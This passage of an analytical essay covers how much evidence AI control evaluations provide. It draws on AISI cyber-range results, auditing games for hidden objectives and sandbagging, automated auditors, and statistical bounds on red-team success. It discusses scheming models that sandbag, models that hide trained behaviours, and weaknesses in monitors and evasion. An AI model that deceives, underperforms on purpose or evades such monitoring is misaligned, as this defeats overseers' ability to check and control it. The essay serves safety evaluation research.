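AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weakness for models to find. The table combines the results in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) with the times and costs reported in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

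| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve independent runs give 95% confidence that the true success rate on this range is above about 78%. Both Astra models cost roughly $10 or $11 per hour, so the newer one was cheaper because it was faster. GPT-5.6 Sol's zero successes are weak evidence that it can't complete the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that, in AISI's view, the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

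Several copies of a model can run at once, so their total run time can exceed the elapsed time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a span of at most 96 hours. Half of the twelve runs took at least 15.4 hours each and none took less than 5 hours 18 minutes, so together they took at least 124 hours. AISI must therefore have had some runs going at the same time.

Some press coverage compared the fastest run on Zero Energy, about five hours, with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares passing a test with building it. A useful comparison would need the time human attackers take on Zero Energy, which neither Thesis9 nor Constantin gives. AISI did estimate the human time for The Last Ones, but it measured the model's effort in tokens instead of hours. These accounts therefore don't give both human and model times for either range.

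### No defenders and a head start

Neither network had active defenders. In The Last Ones, a model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no team watching and responding. The results show that the models could get through these networks, but not whether a defending team would have stopped them.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both look close to perfect on the undefended range, where being slow doesn't hurt an intruder because nobody is looking for it. If defenders had noticed each intrusion halfway through, they would have had about 21 hours to respond to a typical GPT-6 Astra run, but less than 8 to respond to a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run. A company whose staff read their alerts once a day might catch the older model most of the time and the newer one much less often.

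Results from Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking ability, suggest how much the missing defenders could matter. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, but in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* they scored 52% and 51% on short challenges about evasion. A large jump in general hacking ability brought almost no improvement in evasion, which is closer to what a control evaluation tests than breaking in is. The tests differ in length and difficulty, and avoiding security software is not the same as avoiding a suspicious colleague, but the range results would still have been a very poor predictor of the evasion scores.

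A setup mistake by AISI also gave the models in Zero Energy more initial access to internal systems than intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. If, for illustration, an outside attacker gained that foothold 10% of the time and always succeeded from there, its overall success rate would be 10%. The test would measure 100%, because it starts after the foothold. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

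For a control evaluation, the lack of defenders weakens the inference more than the head start does. A model that maintains a company's software already has access to its systems, with whatever permissions its job requires. The developer needs to know whether monitoring would catch the model, and Zero Energy had nobody monitoring. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking, so the results do not describe public use. Switching them off is reasonable, though, when the question is what a model could do if it tried.

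### Counting tokens instead of hours

A model's effort is in one respect easier to measure than a person's, because a computer can count every token, while the Chalmers students forgot to write down their hours. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Drew Breunig noticed in AISI's April results that more tokens kept producing more progress, and argued that a defender now has to use more tokens to find weaknesses than attackers will use to exploit them.

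Under the $K/t$ rule for finding faults, that would not be enough. With $K = 1$, an attacker who prepares for as long as the defender still has an even chance of finding a way in. The defender has to prepare for nine times as long as the attacker to reduce that chance to 10%.

A developer could avoid having to convert human hours into tokens by having the model itself play the red team. The developer would then know exactly how many tokens of preparation a failed attack had used, and preparation for a real attack would be measured in the same unit. But a scheming model has an obvious reason to do badly when asked to attack the developer's safeguards, so the developer would need to be able to tell whether it was trying.

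### What auditors found in 160 hours

In auditing games, one group of people gives a model a secret, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. These games show how much people accomplish per hour as their access and the game's difficulty change. However, the searchers are on the defending side, so their hours are not attack preparation.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training scored it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The result is encouraging, but the same people can't repeat the game because they now know the answer.

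A harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), went much worse. AISI and its partners ran it to find out whether people could spot sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team of about the same size had to identify which ones.

| Stage | Blue team's person-hours | Access | Result |
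|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game with simple models | 40 | Reading and prompting | Mostly successful, one sandbagging model missed |
| Final game, phase one | 160 | The models' internals as well | 1 of 5 models right |
| Final game, phase two | 80 more | Training the models as well | 2 of 5 models right |

In phase one, the blue team was over 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and the only model it judged fit to deploy was one of the two sandbagging models. Tossing a coin for each of the five models would have classified two or three correctly on average.

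The blue team did best in the stage with the fewest hours, because the models were easier. It did better in phase two than in phase one in half the time, but the extra access may not explain all of the improvement, since the team had already spent 160 hours on the same five models. It also ran out of time before it could use its new access everywhere. Taylor and colleagues think that with more time it would probably have corrected two more answers, bringing its total to four out of five, but they made this estimate after learning which models were which.

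Even the 160 hours understate the blue team's preparation. They count only the time after the team received the models, and it had developed most of its methods before then. A red team that reports only its hours on site also leaves out the earlier work on its methods.

Taylor and colleagues found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the relevant test made it show its full ability. This worked on every sandbagging model, but training on answers from other tests did not work. A developer that wants a model to attack the developer's safeguards could therefore bring out the model's ability at attacks for which a worked example already exists, but it would have no example to train on for an attack that nobody has thought of. Taylor and colleagues also warn that because people had trained their models to underperform, those models' full ability may be easier to bring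 out than that of a model that holds back without having been trained to.

### Automated auditors

Researchers can get more than a handful of results by replacing the human players with a model. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an automated auditor that found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an automated auditor on five models. The pair judged all five correctly, catching the three that sabotaged their work and accusing neither of the two that did not. Only one or two out of five were right in the sandbagging game, but Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs in the 2026 study to hide what they were doing.

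Sheshadri and colleagues went furthest, with 56 models that were each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and not to confess it. Their automated auditor wrote 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses at the behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. It tried each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set, which is more than any game with human auditors could include.

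The auditor had the same token allowance throughout, but its success rate varied. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Tokens are more exact than hours, but they are no better as a measure of preparation if the tools and the target can change the result this much.

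One case allows a rough price for access. A particular model was sceptical of laws regulating AI but did not admit to it, and the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone. With either of two extra tools, it did so in 15 of 16. If 1 in 16 is the true rate, the auditor would need about 43 independent runs without the tool to have the same chance as one run with it. (A single success in 16 is thin evidence, so 43 could easily be 10 or several hundred.)

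Some tools made the auditor worse. With one that was meant to make the models more honest, its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the models confessed to faults they did not have and the auditor pursued those instead of the real ones. The argument that extra preparation cannot hurt assumes that the player ignores whatever isn't useful. This auditor didn't, and a red team may not either. If evaluators give a red team a thousand pages of documentation at the start, they should not assume that its result is an upper limit just because it had more to prepare with.

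### When the hours convert

A developer can convert human red-team hours into a claim about a model if people and that specific model have both attempted similar tasks under the same rules, including the rules about retries and getting caught. The developer also needs some reason to think the model was trying.

Suppose a developer has done this on several tasks and found that the model needs between 1 million and 4 million tokens to do what a person does in an hour (all figures invented). A red team that failed after 200 hours would have done work that takes the model at least 200 million tokens. If the deployed model could use no more than 50 million tokens for planning, the red team prepared at least four times as much as the model could, and its failure is good evidence that the model would fail too.

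Suppose instead that the tasks gave rates from 100,000 to 100 million tokens an hour. At the lowest rate, the model's 50 million tokens would equal 500 hours of human work, and the red team would have had less than half the model's budget. At the highest rate, they would equal half an hour. With a range this wide, the red team's 200 hours would be almost no evidence about the model, and averaging the rates would hide this. Wide ranges are likely because speed differs so much between reading, searching and having a new idea.

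Evaluators often use human red teams to look for holes in safeguards, which doesn't require converting human hours into model preparation time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that one staff member with substantial access spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents findings from a human red-team exercise alongside tests of the models. The report separates what AI agents are able to do from whether the safeguards would give them an opportunity, so the human hours do not have to represent the model's ability.

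Converting human red-team hours into an equivalent amount of model preparation is least reliable when the human attack failed and the model is about to be replaced. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026 and never solved Zero Energy. By mid-November, AISI had a model that solved it every time, by doing what AISI called original security research. An exchange rate measured on the July model would not have predicted this. A developer that gave its red team two or even four times that model's budget would have been relying on a margin that lasted about four months.

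## What a result supports when the budgets were unequal

A developer often knows which side had the advantage in a test, even without a way to convert human hours into an equivalent amount of model preparation. If a red team was better prepared than the real attacker and still failed, the real attacker will probably fail too. The real attacker will probably succeed if a less-prepared red team did. A win by the side with the advantage is much weaker evidence about the defence, because it is roughly what anyone would have expected.

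### Four results and their weight

How much unequal budgets weaken a result as evidence depends on how often good and bad defences would produce the same result. A defence is adequate here if it would stop the attacker the developer expects. Suppose the developer initially gives its own defence a 50% chance of being adequate. Suppose also, using invented figures, that a well-prepared red team beats 40% of adequate defences and 95% of inadequate ones, while a poorly prepared team beats 2% of adequate defences and 30% of inadequate ones.

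The well-prepared team then fails against 60% of adequate defences but only 5% of inadequate ones. If it fails, the probability that the defence is adequate rises from 50% to $0.60/(0.60 + 0.05)$, or 92%. The same calculation gives the other three figures.

| Probability that the defence is adequate | Defence held | Defence failed |
|---|---|---|
| Well-prepared red team | 92% | 30% |
| Poorly prepared red team | 58% | 6% |

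A poorly prepared red team's failure is only weak evidence that a defence is adequate, because that team would also have failed against most inadequate defences. Its success is almost decisive evidence that the defence is inadequate, provided that the team used only what the real attacker would have. A setup mistake that gives the red team extra access, as happened in AISI's Zero Energy tests, can turn a poorly prepared team into a well-prepared one.

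The well-prepared team's success lowers the probability only to 30%, but it also shows the developer how the attack worked. The developer can then estimate, as smartcard evaluators do, whether the expected attacker would have had the resources for that attack. That estimate may well be more useful than the percentage.

The 92% depends heavily on the assumption that a well-prepared team beats nearly every inadequate defence. If the team beats only 60% of them, the probability after it fails is 60% instead of 92%. A team that has all the documentation but little skill may therefore belong in the bottom row of the table.

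If the blue team strengthened its defence specially for the test, a successful defence is weaker evidence that the everyday version is adequate. Suppose extra reviewers mean that the well-prepared red team beats only 20% of adequate defences and 50% of inadequate ones. If the defence holds, the probability that the everyday version is adequate is 62% instead of 92%. If it fails, the probability is 29%, almost the same as without the extra reviewers, because an attack that gets past them would presumably get past the usual number too. In GAO's comparison of nuclear plants, the prepared ones lost less than half as often, which suggests that the effect can be at least this large.

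### No success in N hours

A defence that held for 400 hours has done better than one that held for four, and a developer can put a number on the difference if the hazard rate is constant. At a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance that a red team has no success in $N$ hours is $e^{-\lambda N}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

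Engineers use the same formula for machines that have run without breaking down. ReliaWiki's *1P-Exponential Data Analysis with No Failures* gives it as a lower limit on the mean time to failure. For 400 hours of testing, that limit is about 134 hours.

After 400 hours without a success, the upper limit on the hazard rate is 0.0075 per hour. An attacker with $h$ comparable hours therefore succeeds with probability at most $1 - e^{-0.0075h}$.

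| Attacker's hours | Upper limit on the chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3% |
| 40 | 26% |
| 400 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

These are upper limits, not estimates. The true hazard rate could be a fiftieth of the limit, and then an attacker with 1,000 hours would succeed about 14% of the time. A 400-hour test with no successful attacks is therefore consistent both with an attacker who would probably fail given 1,000 hours and with one who would almost certainly succeed.

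By the same formula, a red team needs about 2,300 hours without a success to bring the limit for a 40-hour attacker down to a reassuring 5%. That is 58 times as long as the attacker has. A red team with twice the attacker's time leaves the limit at 78%, and one with four times as much leaves it at 53%. Few developers could give a red team 58 times the attacker's time, so most will have to rely partly on understanding why the attacks failed, which the formula doesn't account for.

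### When the assumptions break

If the red team spends much of the test learning, its early hours provide little evidence about an attacker who already knows the system. Suppose the team needs 300 hours to complete the learning phase that the Chalmers researchers described, and has almost no chance of success until then. Only the last 100 hours are then useful evidence about an attacker who has worked in the company for months, and the upper limit on that attacker's chance of success in 40 hours is 70%, not 26%. For an attacker who also starts with no knowledge of the system and has only 40 hours, 26% is too high.

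A red team that tries its best ideas first has a falling hazard rate. Its early hours are more dangerous than average, so the formula understates what a short attack can achieve. Suppose the rate falls as $K/t$ after a first hour in which nothing can succeed. A result of 400 hours without a successful attack is compatible with $K = 0.5$, and an independent attacker with 40 hours could have an 84% chance of success. For long attacks, the formula overstates the chance of success, because the later hours add less risk than the formula assigns to them.

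Duplicated effort also makes the limit too low. If the red team spent half its hours repeating attacks that colleagues had already tried, the test provides only 200 hours of evidence, and the limit for the 40-hour attacker rises to 45%. In an extreme case, forty copies of one model that each spend ten hours on the same ideas provide only ten hours of evidence.

The limit can be too low or too high for a different attacker. If a new model does in one hour what took the red team five, its 40 hours equal 200 red-team hours, and the limit becomes 78%. If the red team could try as often as it liked, but the company would shut the model down after a failed attempt, the limit is probably too high.

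### Failures that nobody has found yet

The $3/N$ rule applies only when no attack succeeded. If some attacks succeeded and the blue team then fixed every hole they used, the developer can use the Good–Turing estimate for how often an attack would succeed through some other hole. The estimate is based on how many holes the red team used exactly once.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the method while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Part of each message's key was a group of three letters from a codebook, and German officers chose some groups much more often than others. Turing wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a group that his team had already seen.

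The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* reproduces the problem in a small simulation. Among 2,000 messages, 802 used a group that appeared nowhere else in the sample. The estimated chance that the next message would use a new group was therefore 802/2,000, or 40.1%. In a check on 1,000 further messages, the actual figure was 41.2%.

The method works because any of the 2,000 messages could just as easily have come last. A message whose group appears nowhere else would have introduced a new group if it had come last. This is true of 802 messages, so about 40% of future messages should belong to groups not yet seen.

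Suppose 20 of a red team's 200 attempts in a control evaluation succeed, using six holes 8, 6, 2, 2, 1 and 1 times. Two holes were used exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next attempt will succeed through an undiscovered hole is 2 in 200, or 1%. Repairing all six holes should therefore cut the success rate from 10% to about 1%, as long as the red team carries on in the same way and the repairs create no new holes.

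A related formula from ecology estimates the number of undiscovered holes as $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_1$ is the number of holes found exactly once and $f_2$ is the number found exactly twice. Here the formula gives one. Both estimates are very rough because the counts are so small.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these methods to fuzzing by treating each path through a program as a species. He ran a fuzzer for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

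New paths had become about nine times rarer by 24 hours, but someone watching the fuzzer's ordinary display might have concluded that the search had picked up. At 12 hours, the latest new path was 18 minutes old, while at 24 hours it was 31 seconds old.

The estimate of how many paths were missing was less accurate. At 12 hours, the formula implied that about 1,400 remained, but the fuzzer had found only 448 more by the end of the week, when it had apparently found nearly all the paths it could reach.

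These figures describe only what that fuzzer could generate from the example files it started with. The same limit applies to red teams. If a team never thinks of bribing a reviewer, its count of holes seen once will not include bribery.

The estimate also becomes too low when testers learn from their discoveries. In one forecast in the same experiment, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes, and Böhme used that data to predict it would reach 71.7% after fifteen. The fuzzer reached 83.3%, because it had been building new inputs from earlier successful ones.

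Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for non-adaptive testing substantially understate the risk that remains after adaptive testing. The estimators assume that the chance of finding a particular error stays the same, but in adaptive testing it rises as the search goes on. A tester who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might have needed to continue for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk was that low. They also proposed estimators that correct for this, but these are for fuzzers, and people adapt in less regular ways.

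The estimate can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, point out that one lucky input can open up a new region of a program. In their invented example, the hundredth input does this, and the number of pieces of code seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing that by the 100 inputs gives an estimated probability of 10.21, which is impossible.

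Lee and Böhme's remedy is to count the inputs that reached something no other input reached, instead of counting the things they reached. Three of the hundred inputs did, which gives an estimate of 3%. On real programs, a tester who relied on the old estimate would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping as one who used the new estimate. An evaluator can do the same by counting an attack that reveals five related holes as one discovery. This does not correct the error from adaptation, which is probably the larger of the two errors for a human red team.

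### Minutes of resistance

Safe makers have for many years reported how long their products resist attack. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) has classes such as TL-15 and TL-30, where the number is in minutes. According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two skilled testers attack the door of a TL-15 safe after studying the manufacturer's drawings. The safe passes if they cannot open the door or make a six-square-inch hole in 15 minutes. The clock runs only while they are using their tools, so they can stop to think for as long as they like.

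The TL-15 test for safes gives the attackers full knowledge, lets them move second and sets no limit on planning, but it times the attack itself to the minute. A buyer can therefore compare that time with how long a burglar would have, without agreeing with the laboratory about who the burglar will be. For example, a TL-15 safe is enough for a shop whose guard passes every ten minutes, but not for one that stands empty all weekend.

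Ratings can also depend on what the attacker is trying to avoid. The General Services Administration, which buys supplies for the American government, lists three resistance times for the Class 5 containers that hold secret documents (GSA, 2026). They resist forced entry for 10 man-minutes, which could be two people working for five minutes. They resist covert entry, which leaves traces that an ordinary user would miss, for 30 man-minutes. They resist surreptitious entry, which leaves no trace that an inspector could find, for 20 man-hours. The DoD Lock Program's *GSA Approved Security Vault Doors* gives the same three times for certain vault doors.

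Avoiding all traces multiplies the required resistance by 120. A protocol could likewise have separate ratings for an attacker that doesn't mind getting caught afterwards and for a scheming model that needs to stay in use.

In *On the Brittleness of Software and the Infeasibility of Security Metrics* (2006), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, doubted that software could have such ratings. He contrasted software with building materials. A wooden wall with a certain spacing of studs, insulation and plasterboard resists fire for one hour, and a thicker one resists it for two. Software always has bugs, and some bugs in security software will be security holes. An attacker who has found a hole may get through almost immediately, and nobody can measure how long a clever attacker will take to find one. Attackers can also buy their own copy of the software and practise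 on it at home.

Adding layers helps less than one might hope, because a layer that an attacker has broken no longer protects the next one. A lock with two 100-position dials takes at most 200 tries to open if the first dial clicks when it is right, but up to 10,000 if the lock opens only when both are right and gives no other sign. Bellovin thought layered software was like the lock that clicks. He saw two possible solutions, both of which needed new technology: software that closes a hole behind the attacker, or a way to combine layers so that their strengths multiply.

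Bellovin debated this with Andrew Jaquith at a workshop, and USENIX, a computing association, published an account of it. Jaquith conceded that measurements would eventually need a theory behind them, but advised, "let's get started measuring something, for Heaven's sake". In *Measuring Security*, Stolfo, Bellovin and Evans say that every such metric has the same basic difficulty, because reducing a complex system to a number always requires assumptions.

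Bellovin's objection is convincing against calling something "a 400-hour protocol", as if the hours were a property like the thickness of steel. It has less force against the statement that a particular team attacked the protocol for 400 hours without success. That is a record of what happened, and readers can decide how much to infer from it.

The strength of some safeguards in a protocol does not depend on the attacker's ignorance. Random checks on a model's changes, for example, are just as risky for an attacker who knows about them. But if a monitor overlooks a particular phrase, the attack takes no time once somebody has found the phrase. How long a safeguard withstood attack is therefore a better guide to future attacks when the safeguard is of the first kind.

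### What a report has to state

Reports often leave out how long the testing lasted. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a security company whose fuzzer helped certify medical devices. The certification scheme set neither a minimum amount of fuzzing nor an acceptable level of remaining risk. Individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience, so two devices with the same certificate could have undergone very different amounts of testing.

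Sandia's *Red Team Metrics* (2008) describes an adversary by its time, need for stealth, tolerance for risk, number of people, knowledge and skill, tools, and any inside access. It treats money mainly as a way to get more of the others. A control evaluation needs the same details for both sides, as well as a record of how the contest ran.

| What the report states | How a reader uses it |
|---|---|
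| Hours of preparation and of actual attack, and how many people or copies of a model shared them | Supplies $N$. Setting-up time, report writing and duplicated work do not count |
| What each side knew, and what it could access | If the red team knew less than the attacker would, the success rate is too low |
| Rounds of practice and feedback on each side | If the red team could learn from failures that would have ended a real attack, the success rate is too high |
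| Which side fixed its plan first, and what the other side saw of it | If the red team had to commit before seeing a defence that the attacker could study, the success rate is too low |
| Changes to the defence before and after the test | Temporary reinforcements make the success rate too low for everyday use. Later repairs mean that the result describes an older version |

The report should also define a successful attack and explain how the evaluators would have noticed one. If the red team leaked a file and nobody realised, the evaluators will have counted a success as a failure. Böhme makes the equivalent point about fuzzing, where a statistical guarantee covers only the kinds of error that the testing tool can detect.

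Suppose a company announces that its protocol withstood 400 hours of attack. Its report says that the red team spent 160 of those hours setting up equipment and writing up findings, that it saw a summary of the protocol but not the rules themselves, and that the company had twice its usual number of reviewers that week. Only 240 hours of attack remain, which raises the upper limit on a 40-hour attacker's chance of success from 26% to 39%. The limit should be higher still, because the red team lacked the rules and faced extra reviewers. Readers can't tell from the report how much higher, but they can tell that the next test should give the red team the rules and use the usual number of reviewers.
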